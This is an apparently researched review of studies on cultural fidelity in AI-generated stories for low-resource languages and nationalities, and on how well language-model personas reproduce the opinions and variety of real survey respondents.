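GPT-4o's stories matched native speakers' stories on culture, while GPT-4 Turbo's questions were shallower than those native speakers wrote. GPT-4o may really have done better, since it is the newer model and was prompted for cultural values. But Pranida and colleagues' rating could not have detected the shallowness that Putri and colleagues described. A story passed if it contained norms, values or symbols that fit the language, and one symbol was enough, so both cracker questions would pass too.

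Two sample stories in the paper illustrate the problem. One, which could come from a travel guide, explains that *gudeg* is a traditional Yogyakarta dish of young jackfruit simmered for hours in coconut milk and usually eaten in the morning. The other, an example of how to write the stories, is about a Sundanese wedding with a *sawéran*, a ritual in which the family traditionally scatters coins and sweets among the guests. At this wedding there were door prizes, and one woman went home with a rice cooker. Both stories deserve a yes, but only the wedding story shows what people now do with the custom.

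The rating also applies to one story at a time, so it doesn't penalize repetition. Fifty stories about *gudeg* could each earn a yes and score 100% as a set. Native speakers already score 96% in Sundanese, which leaves almost no room for text richer than GPT-4o's to score higher.

The later, published version of the study, *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), concludes that the generated stories match those by native speakers on "cultural fidelity". The ratings support only the narrower claim that the two kinds of story contain something recognisably Javanese or Sundanese about equally often. Such markers can appear in an otherwise generic plot, as *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) finds in other generated stories.

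It would help to ask raters a more specific question, as *The Masked Advantage* (2026) did when it asked whether a test question requires local cultural knowledge to answer correctly. The question about the New Order does, but the one about where mountains are found does not. This criterion is also easier to apply than a general impression. In *TALES* (2025), a study of stories in Indian languages, only 77.5% of participants agreed on whether questions had a cultural element.

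Using more than two grades can also help, but only if the top grade is hard to reach. In *SEADialogues* (2025), GPT-4o mini's Javanese dialogues averaged 2.93 out of 3 for cultural relevance. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 reserved for text that was consistently and accurately grounded in Filipino culture. A native speaker gave GPT-4o mini's Tagalog data an average of 2.74 on that scale. The languages and tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a rating near the maximum is hard to interpret without the wording of the scale.

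Developers cannot yet safely leave these judgements to a model. In *SEADialogues*, automatic ratings of cultural relevance had correlations below 0.2 with people's ratings in Indonesian, though they did better in Javanese.

### Training a student on the stories

Pranida and colleagues also used the stories to train XLM-R, a small multilingual model, to choose the right ending. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over all tests, the model scored 72.7% after training on GPT-4o's stories, 69.4% after training on uncorrected machine translations, and 62.8% after training on the original Indonesian stories. However, the Indonesian set was half the size and in a different language from the tests.

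The average conceals large differences between the tests:

| Test stories | Trained on GPT-4o's stories | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese, by native speakers | 83.7% | 65.7% |
| Sundanese, by native speakers | 76.6% | 74.3% |
| Javanese, edited translation | 63.6% | 70.5% |
| Sundanese, edited translation | 67.2% | 67.2% |

Most of GPT-4o's advantage comes from the Javanese test stories written by native speakers. Pranida and colleagues point out that the students did best when the training and test stories had similar topics. GPT-4o and the native speakers wrote from the same list of topics, while the translated training and test stories both came from Indonesian collections.

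The correct endings in the native speakers' Javanese stories also tended to repeat words from the story. A rule that picks the ending with the most words in common with the story scored 72.4% without any training, higher than the student trained on translations. GPT-4o's stories could have taught the student trained on them to look for repeated words, so some of the 18-point gap may reflect this rather than knowledge of Javanese life.

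The researchers kept all the Javanese and Sundanese stories by native speakers for testing, so they trained no student model on them. The experiment therefore shows that training on directly generated stories can work better than training on machine-translated ones, but not how it compares with training on stories by native speakers. A fair test would train one student on, say, 400 of the native speakers' Javanese stories and another on 400 by GPT-4o on the same topics, then test both on the remaining human stories.

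Direct generation did not beat translation in every comparison. When the researchers trained a larger model to write the ending itself, they measured how much wording its endings shared with reference endings. On both measures and in both languages, the version trained on translations matched the references more closely than the version trained on Claude's stories. However, people who compared the endings slightly preferred the model trained on Claude's stories.

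The study of questions provides a little indirect evidence against translated training data. Aya, an open multilingual model trained on a large amount of translated text, did much worse on the native speakers' questions than on the generated ones. Putri and colleagues think the translations caused this. That is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because Aya differs from the other models in many ways.

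### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and models have since become more fluent. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini on six Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers rated the fluency of the models' paragraphs from 1 to 5. When the prompt gave only a language and a topic, the average ratings were 4.8 for Indonesian, 4.4 for Javanese, 2.6 for Acehnese and 1.6 for Hitu, a language with almost no digital text.

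The models still write in the wrong language too often. About 25% of the words in the Javanese output and 84% in the Hitu output were not in that language's dictionary. The Javanese figure is probably too high, since no dictionary is complete. All three generators are the cheaper models in their families, so the best models may do better.

Adding dictionary words and a few human-written examples to the prompt cut the share of missing words to 6% in Hitu. But it made the Javanese paragraphs less fluent, with an average fluency score of 3.8. The dictionary mainly recorded Yogyakarta Javanese, and the annotator, who spoke the Arekan dialect, found some of the words unfamiliar. Text can be correct Javanese without matching the way its intended readers speak. *LoraxBench* (2025), a test in 20 Indonesian languages, similarly found that models handled polite registers less well.

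Better fluency does not show that the content has become more local. Sinanta and colleagues did not rate cultural content or train a student model. *MSQA* (2026), which tests models on local facts in 11 languages, warns that fluent language can give a false impression of cultural understanding. It found substantial gaps in the models' knowledge, and the models often answered unfamiliar questions with high confidence.

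Models can nevertheless score higher than people on questions about a country's regions. In *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), which used Indonesian questions that take several steps to answer, models averaged 86% on one group of provinces and people averaged 84%. The paper attributes this to training data covering the regions more evenly than a single person's experience does.

Models may not use that knowledge when they write. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu, and found far more repetition in their titles than in those of human-written stories. A current model can very likely explain what *rambak* crackers are made of. Researchers could test whether it would bring them up by giving it the original list of concepts and the annotators' instructions, then counting the different local customs in its questions.

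## Cultural details and plots in generated stories

A thousand-word story gives a generator more room to use what it has learned about a place than a quiz question or a four-sentence story does. It also has a plot, so readers can see whether changing the country changes the events or only details such as food.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. Each prompt asked for a "1500 word potential" story of one nationality. They added "potential" because the model often summarised existing novels in early tests without the word.

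The typical American story begins with a woman returning to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. The locals have lost touch with their history, or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old ways until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In most of the Norwegian stories, a girl meets a guardian spirit in the forest and learns that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance by organising the village or coming to terms with herself. The titles also repeat, with 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories called "The Whispering Pines" and 23 of the 50 American titles beginning with "The Last Train".

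Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, found the Norwegian details unconvincing. Freya is a rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests seldom grow beside fjords. They suggest that the model describes most countries as an outsider would, because it learns which words tend to occur together. Websites for American tourists use "fjord" near "cruise", and perhaps near the Disney film *Frozen*, while a newspaper in a fjord town would use it near ferries, bridges and fishing. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it against the training data because OpenAI has not published it.

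The plot does not seem very Norwegian either. In Norway's best-known folktales, Askeladden (the Ash Lad) leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never goes back. But folktales are an odd standard for modern fiction, and many Norwegians today presumably write about going home.

Romance is almost absent from the stories, and serious conflict is mild. The Palestinian stories have soldiers and army patrols, but the words "gun" and "kill" never appear. In one story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and after years of murals, vigils and protests abroad, a peace agreement lets them return. The opponents in the Israeli stories tend to be vague, such as a developer who wants to clear an olive grove. Hardly anyone dies in the conflict, so a student model trained on these stories would learn little about the war's deaths. Rettberg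 and Wigers suspect both the filtering of violent text from the training data and later safety tuning, but their data cannot separate the two.

The researchers counted words across the whole collection but did not count plots. They read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled stories from many other countries, and asked colleagues about places they knew. The claim that one plot dominates everywhere therefore rests on a sample of stories from one small model. People also mass-produce this plot. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American maker of sentimental television films. In 40% of them, the protagonist returns to the small town where she grew up.

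### Templated and holistic localization

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* offers a way to measure the pattern. It first distinguishes two ways of fitting a story to a culture. One of these, templated localization, puts cultural markers into a story that is otherwise the same for every culture. In the paper's example, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball practice, gets too much change and returns it. In the Indian version, Biren buys a samosa after cricket practice.

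In holistic localization, the culture shapes the plot, setting, themes and values as well as the markers. Biren is now an auto-rickshaw driver at the end of his shift. His last ride was short but took 45 minutes in Mumbai's traffic, and he is almost home when he finds that the passenger has left a bag behind. He is tired but turns round. Swapping the nouns would not be enough to turn this into a story about Mark in Pittsburgh.

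The researchers had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with five versions of each combination. This gave about 120,000 stories per model, which they analysed in four steps.

1. They scored how strongly each word w goes with each nationality c, using normalised pointwise mutual information: log[p(w,c) / (p(w) × p(c))] ÷ −log p(w,c). The score is 0 when the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when neither occurs without the other.
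2. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story.
3. They masked the highest-scoring words, a larger percentage each time, until the classifier did no better than chance.
4. They measured how similar the masked stories were to each other, partly by the share of four-word sequences that two stories have in common.

The sentences "Mark ate a sandwich after baseball practice" and "Biren ate a samosa after cricket practice" share no four-word sequences, so their similarity is 0. Masking the cultural markers turns both into "___ ate a ___ after ___ practice", which raises the similarity to 1. Two holistic stories would still differ after masking.

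For GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored 0.968 out of 1 on the intact stories, where guessing would score 0.005. Its score fell to chance once the researchers masked the top 11% of the vocabulary. For the other models, this took masking 9% to 17%. Masking random words lowered the scores less.

These percentages count distinct words, so they do not mean that the remaining 83% to 91% of a story's text is the same for every country. The classifier also learned from intact stories, where names and places made the task easy, so it may never have learned to use plots. A classifier trained on masked stories might still find differences.

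The similarity scores suggest that some differences do remain, though they are small:

| GPT-4o mini, two stories on the same topic | Shared four-word sequences, intact | Shared four-word sequences, masked |
|---|---|---|
| For the same nationality | 2.17% | 2.47% |
| For different nationalities | 1.61% | 2.06% |

After masking, stories for different nationalities shared 83% as many sequences as stories for the same one, up from 74% before. Changing the nationality therefore makes little difference to the remaining wording. But the overlap is only about 2%, so the model writes mostly new sentences around stock phrases rather than filling in a template. "There lived a young boy named" occurs in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" in stories for 192. Many stories also include a school with a local-sounding name, such as Maplewood for Canada and Sakura for Japan. For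 South Korea, one of the names is Hanbok, a traditional costume.

Shared phrases are only indirect evidence of shared plots, because two stories can tell the same plot in different words. The study's word counts cover every nationality but cannot identify plots. Rettberg and Wigers examined plots, but for far fewer countries. Because the two studies agree, together they support templated localization more strongly than either does alone, at least for models of that generation.

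### Offensive markers

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* also compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that raters had scored as inoffensive (−1), neutral (0) or offensive (1 to 5). Matches were rare. For GPT-4o mini, fewer than 2% of the markers matched even for Australia, which had the highest share. Of the 156 countries in both datasets, 61 had at least one match. On average, the matching words were neutral or inoffensive for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

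The paper's summary, that markers from 19 countries are "on average, offensive", overstates the problem because the average covers only the few markers that matched the list. GPT-4o mini's ten highest averages, from 3.67 for Tunisia and Syria to 2.33 for Guinea and Gambia, are all multiples of a third. A single word scored by three raters would produce such an average, so some of these averages may come from one word.

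Word matching also ignores context. If "poor" were on a country's list, a story about a poor girl who becomes a doctor would still count as a match. The result is a good reason to read the stories for those 19 countries before training on them, but it does not show how often the stories are insulting.

### What Indian readers found wrong

Neither study asked systematically whether the local details were correct. The researchers behind *TALES* began by showing stories by GPT-4 to 24 participants in India, in focus groups and individual surveys. They sorted the complaints into seven kinds of misrepresentation:

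| Kind | Example from a generated story | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka | Serving meat there would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | A whole city does not celebrate one couple |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian man | Many South Indians prefer tea |
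| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has *rangoli* floor art | The local art is *alpana* |
| Factual error | Latur has a name for agricultural prosperity | The district is prone to drought |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *Phuphaji* | The word means an aunt's husband |
| Logical error | The priest at the local temple is Father Thomas | He would be at a church |

The clichés are the hardest to catch automatically, because each detail can be true. One participant summed up the overall impression: "I would say the writer is not from India."

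For the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places marked errors in 540 stories by six models, in English and 13 Indian languages. They found at least one error in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.42 per story. These figures include errors in spelling, grammar and logic, and language errors made up much of the total outside English. Cultural inaccuracies, narrowly defined, averaged 0.8 per story in English and 0.4 in the low-resource languages. The stories in the low-resource languages also had fewer cultural details to get wrong, so their lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the models handled those cultures better.

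The same problem affects comparisons between models:

| Model | Errors per story | Cultural details per story | Details misrepresented | Relatability, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 46 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 70 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors, partly because it included the fewest cultural details, so a developer who compared only error counts would choose it. Gemini included almost twice as many details and got a smaller share of them wrong, so a generator can include more cultural detail without having a higher error rate.

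### Knowing a culture and writing from it

*TALES* then turned the marked errors into 1,683 questions, which GPT-4.1 drafted and people checked. On average, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. They did about as well on the questions that came from their own mistakes. In English, GPT-4.1 answered 75.7% of those correctly and Gemini 78.0%. If missing knowledge had caused all the mistakes, each model should have done badly on these questions. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain only some of the mistakes, though a larger share in Indian languages.

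Answering the questions was easier than writing the stories, however. By the paper's counts, 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% of those in Indian languages. These formats make guessing easier, which may account for some of the gap between the languages. The wording of a question can also provide a hint that is missing when a model writes a story. One question asks which of three Odia dishes is typically missing from wedding feasts, which reveals that one of them does not belong.

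*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested this difference by asking models the same 59 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. High multiple-choice scores did not carry over to open-ended answers, and most models did about equally badly in English and Igbo. The paper concludes that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. On this view, choosing correctly from a list shows only that a model can recognise an answer, not that it knows the culture. Both explanations may be right for different cultures, since models have probably seen far more text about Indian weddings than about Igbo ones.

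Sometimes a model has the knowledge but needs a cue to use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions in English that named the culture with questions in the local language that did not. Models usually did more than 10 percentage points better when the prompt named the culture. Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the local-language question greatly reduced the gap. A missing cue cannot explain the errors in *TALES*, though, because those prompts named the town where the story took place.

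Having the model list relevant cultural knowledge before it writes may help more. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the right meaning of a culturally specific phrase from a list and then mistranslated it. Several models translated better when they first listed and explained such phrases, then used that list while translating. A story generator could similarly list what usually happens at an Odia wedding before describing one. The benefit might be smaller, because a story generator has no fixed text to work from and must also decide which customs matter to the plot.

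### The lessons people and models draw

Holistic localization includes values, which masked words and lists of errors don't measure well. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested how people and models interpret stories rather than how they write them. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588. For a Korean novel, a Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o, answering as a Japanese reader, wrote "Self-sacrifice can bring great love".

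The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were more similar to human-written morals than human-written morals were to each other, and readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones. This is consistent with preference tuning, which rewards typical answers. But the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals. The models also favoured common values such as security and benevolence, and expressed power, achievement and hedonism less often than people did.

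GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as containing none of the ten values in a standard psychological scheme, compared with only 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini as the labeller, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The difference is in the same direction with both labellers, but the labels are too unreliable to establish its size.

The study is good evidence that models draw a narrower range of lessons than people do, but weak evidence that they erase differences between cultures. The morals people drew hardly differed by language. Those from two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those from two people writing in the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The human morals also came from hundreds of people, while each model is in effect one author, and one author would repeat a favourite lesson in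 any language.

### Prompts, newer models and human baselines

Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that a one-line prompt is a poor way to get a good story, but they used one to see what the model does by default. A developer making training data could specify much more in the prompt. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* also leaves longer prompts and conversations to future work.

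*Fabula* (2026), a study of writers working with a model, offers a little evidence from professional practice. One writer asked for a Muslim character, and the model supplied a generic Muslim name but changed nothing else in the story. In another remark, a writer wanted an older Central Asian woman to be sassy, like women she knew, but the model kept making the character bland. These are anecdotes, but the writers could ask the model again and still did not get what they wanted.

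Two larger studies compared newer models with human writers. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and gave it to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt described the original story's premise, so it gave more detail than a nationality and a topic. A classifier that used only features such as plot, character and the order of events, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling the models' stories from people's. The models' stories explained their themes more openly and followed tidy plots with a single thread, while people's stories jumped around in time more and left their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous.

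Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used stories from a Reddit forum where several people answer the same prompt. An automatic judge decided which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. When the third story was by a person, the judge chose another person's story over a model's only 31% of the time. When it was by one of the larger models, the judge chose a second story by that model between 74% and about 90% of the time. The models in this test included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible helped only a little.

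Neither study varied the culture, so they show that the range of plots remains narrow in models from early 2026, but not that these models still change only the cultural markers from one country to the next. It is reasonable to guess that they do, since a model with few plots has few to spread across 193 nationalities.

Only one study here compared stories for different cultures with human originals, and it is very small. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 stories in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folktales. On average, the stories were more similar to real texts from their own tradition than to texts from the other two. Asking for a named tradition may therefore work better than asking for "an Indian story". However, names such as "Pabuji", which appeared in both the prompts and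 the originals, could explain some of the similarity. Rathore also considers the stories for different traditions too alike, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66, but doesn't report how alike the originals are on the same measure.

| Study | Models | Human text for comparison | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rettberg and Wigers | GPT-4o mini | None | Country |
| *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and three others | None | Nationality |
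| *TALES* | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four others | None | Town and language |
| Wu and Piper | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five others | 588 morals | Language and story |
| Rathore | Claude Sonnet and Gemini | 42 passages | Tradition |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | 10,272 published stories | Premise |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and eight others | Reddit stories | Premise |

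The three studies that looked most closely at generated stories from different cultures had no human-written stories for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 11% of the vocabulary is a small share. Names, places and foods might reveal the nationality of human-written stories just as easily. The annotators for *TALES* would probably have found mistakes in a novelist's account of their town too, though surely fewer logical errors like the one involving Father Thomas.

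Writing in English may also make the stories less local, but the results do not suggest that switching to other languages is enough. In *TALES*, stories in Indian languages had fewer cultural details and more errors than the English ones. Rathore's prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali produced stories that were less similar to the originals. However, the originals were in English translation and the similarity measure came from a mainly English model, so much of that drop may be an artefact of the comparison.

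Nationality is a crude stand-in for culture, and using it in prompts may partly explain the clichés. A request in English for "a Norwegian story" suggests a reader who is not Norwegian. Human writers also adapt to foreign readers. Rettberg and Wigers mention the "extroverted African novel", a term for books that African authors write more for an international audience than for other Africans. Norwegian authors given the same one-line request might also include a fjord, but none of these studies tested this.

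## How generated text represents social groups and their opinions

Opinion surveys provide human answers to compare with a model's, which most of the story studies lacked. Researchers can give a model a description of a real respondent (a persona), ask it the questions that person answered, and compare the answers. They rarely use the simulated answers for training, but the comparison is a good test of representational fidelity because a survey records which groups are present, how common each opinion is, and how much the members of a group disagree. Developers rely on the same ability to answer as a described person when they have a model write dialogues or rate answers as, for example, a 62-year-old farmer.

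The shortest prompts only name a group, such as Black women in America. Longer ones list a person's age, sex, country, education and social class before the question and its answer options. With a base model, which may not follow instructions, researchers write a short autobiography that ends with "In 2016, I voted for" and record the probability the model assigns to each candidate's name.

### Equal averages, unequal variety

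Suppose 100 members of a group rate a policy from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a model rates it 100 times as a member of the same group.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Among the people, 60 are two points from the mean and 20 are one point from it, so the variance is (60 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 2.6. For the model it is (20 × 1) / 100 = 0.2. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is 1.61 for the people and 0.45 for the model, so the model's is 28% of the people's.

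The real group is bitterly divided and the generated one has hardly any strong views, but anyone who checked only the averages would miss this difference.

### An early success

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the optimistic case with GPT-3, a base model from 2020. They started from the problem that people who write online are not typical of the population. If B is a person's background, the share of people who vote a certain way is the sum, over all backgrounds, of

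P(vote | B) × P(B)

The web misrepresents the share of people with each background, so Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a large survey, and used GPT-3 only to predict how people with a given background vote. They called this "silicon sampling". Each simulated voter had the race, sex, age, ideology, party and churchgoing habits of a real respondent.

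| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, people | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 matched the person's vote, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-3 matched the person's vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-3 matched the person's vote, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The overall match is impressive for such an old model, but the autobiography often made the answer easy to guess, for example by including "I am a strong Republican". For independents, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

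In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as real respondents had done. Readers thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the real ones. They guessed the supposed writer's own party correctly somewhat less often for GPT-3's lists (52.8%) than for people's (60.1%), compared with 33% by chance.

Argyle and colleagues mainly proposed using silicon samples to try out questions before paying people to answer them, and limited their claims to American politics. Later studies have mostly used chat models, whose tuning tends to make their answers less varied than a base model's.

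### How outsiders imagine a group

A persona may also reflect what other people think of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that online text rarely records its author's identity. When a text mentions that someone is blind, a sighted person may well have written it. A model therefore learns what to write after the word "blind" partly from sighted people's ideas about blindness.

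Wang and colleagues compared answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with answers from 3,200 Americans, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers used six measures for each model to check which set its answers resembled more.

| Persona | Closer to outsiders on "What is it like to be...?" | Closer to outsiders on political questions |
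|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 comparisons | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision expressed regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the Mexican border. Blind people presumably hold most of their views on immigration for the same reasons as everyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that the result for White people arises because White Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. The problem disappeared when participants judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote it more positively, because identity made little difference to those answers.

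All four models also flattened groups on almost every measure, meaning that their answers varied less than those of the group's members. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only about three of five possible categories. This comparison is not quite fair, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'. But measures based directly on the text also showed less variation in the models' answers. When playing non-binary people, for example, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

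Flattening also occurs on neutral topics. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared 34 models with people on a task of listing words that begin with a given letter. Many of the models produced a plausible average number of words, but none varied as much as people did, and combining the models did not raise the variation to the human level.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing the label "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though White-sounding names helped less. Developers who only want varied text may not need demographic labels. Personas with details such as a cat called George and a favourite meal produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. They also avoided caricatures like GPT-4's portrayal of a Black woman, which opened messages with "Hey girl!" and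 "Oh, honey".

### Two real people against a model

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared six models with respondents to the World Values Survey in Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked the models, in Spanish, Mandarin or English, 15 questions about living standards, the economy and democracy. For 85 of the 90 combinations of model and question (94.4%), the model's average differed significantly from the human average. This figure describes averages, not individual answers, and some of the differences may be small, because with thousands of respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant.

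The researchers' other test gives a better idea of the size of the error. They drew a few real respondents at random and checked whether their average answer was closer to the full human average than the model's was.

| Real people in the sample | How often they beat the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

By this measure, a model's average was worth between one and two real answers. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a single person's answer will be closer to the true average than the model's estimate 47.5% of the time when the model is off by about 0.64 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, that would be an error of 1.6 points.

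Some of the error may come from the choice of personas rather than from the models. Ivetta and colleagues wrote a persona for each combination of age, sex, education, class and country, and they describe no adjustment for how common each combination is. If they made none, an upper-class person with only primary education counted as much as a far more typical respondent.

Results are better for familiar questions in a well-documented country. Verasight, a polling company that sells surveys of real people, found that simulated samples came within four percentage points of the overall results on common American political questions. But Morris and Leff report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026) that these totals hid many errors in subgroups. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study based on the European Social Survey, reaches the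 conclusion stated in its title. A model can roughly reproduce the average opinion in Sweden, for example, but miss the differences among Swedes.

### Musical taste and stereotypes

Politics may be an unusually easy subject, because people write so much about who votes for whom. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, studied music instead. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as each of 9,249 Americans from a 2012 arts survey, with 60 answers per person across the three models. The resulting 554,940 simulated respondents therefore represent only 9,249 different people. Each persona included age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city.

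| Share who like the genre | People | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Jazz | 28% | 65% | 57% | 32% |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Opera | 10% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Average of all 17 genres | 24% | 46% | 46% | 40% |

The simulated people liked far more music than real people do. Ma and colleagues suspect that tuning models for helpfulness makes them more likely to answer yes, but their study could not test this.

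They also measured how strongly a taste for one genre goes with a taste for another, using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two tastes are unrelated and 1 when each completely determines the other. The models linked the wrong genres, even though their average over all 136 pairs of genres (0.25) was close to people's (0.26). Between blues and classic rock, the figure was 0.40 for people and 0.04 for the models, while between hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 for people and 0.61 for the models. Across all pairs, the models' figures had almost no correlation with people's (0.06).

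Some of the missing links follow from the excessive liking. If nearly everyone likes classic rock, it cannot distinguish blues fans from anyone else. The invented link between hip-hop and bluegrass probably has a different cause. Cramér's V does not show direction, so a high value can mean that fans of one genre dislike the other. That would fit the models' exaggerated ideas about race, which appear in the differences that remain after allowing for the other characteristics:

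| Difference in the share who like a genre | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop, White people compared with others | −11 points | −43 points |
| Bluegrass, White people compared with others | +12 points | +50 points |
| Gospel, White people compared with others | −13 points | −6 points |
| Broadway musicals, women compared with men | +11 points | +56 points |
| Country, women compared with men | +5 points | +1 point |

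Exaggerated differences between groups can hide the loss of variety within them. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men like musicals. If a model generates answers in which all the women and none of the men like them, the overall share is still 50% and the overall variance is unchanged. The loss is visible only within each group, where everyone now gives the same answer.

The models were not consistently worse at simulating minorities. When Ma and colleagues compared each person's full list of tastes with the simulated lists, the match was slightly worse for women and for White, richer and better-educated people, but these characteristics explained only 6% of the variation.

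Ma and colleagues' main explanation is that people write that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but seldom write down everything they listen to. A model therefore learns a society's beliefs about taste better than its actual tastes. If this conjecture is right, customs that people practise but rarely discuss would be especially hard to simulate.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, reached a similar conclusion. It compared data generated by 15 models with seven social surveys on subjects such as marriage, health and attitudes. The comparison covered single variables, relations between them, predictions from several variables at once, and the order of events in people's lives. When a prompt gave few details about a person, the models tended to reduce real variety to a few simple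 types. A model might give nearly everyone a life of study, work, marriage and children in that order, and leave out people who went back to university after a divorce.

Simulated people could pass such checks and still react differently from real ones. Using data from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that the resemblance between simulated and real answers was only weakly related to how well the simulations predicted the treatment's effect. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the predictions worse.

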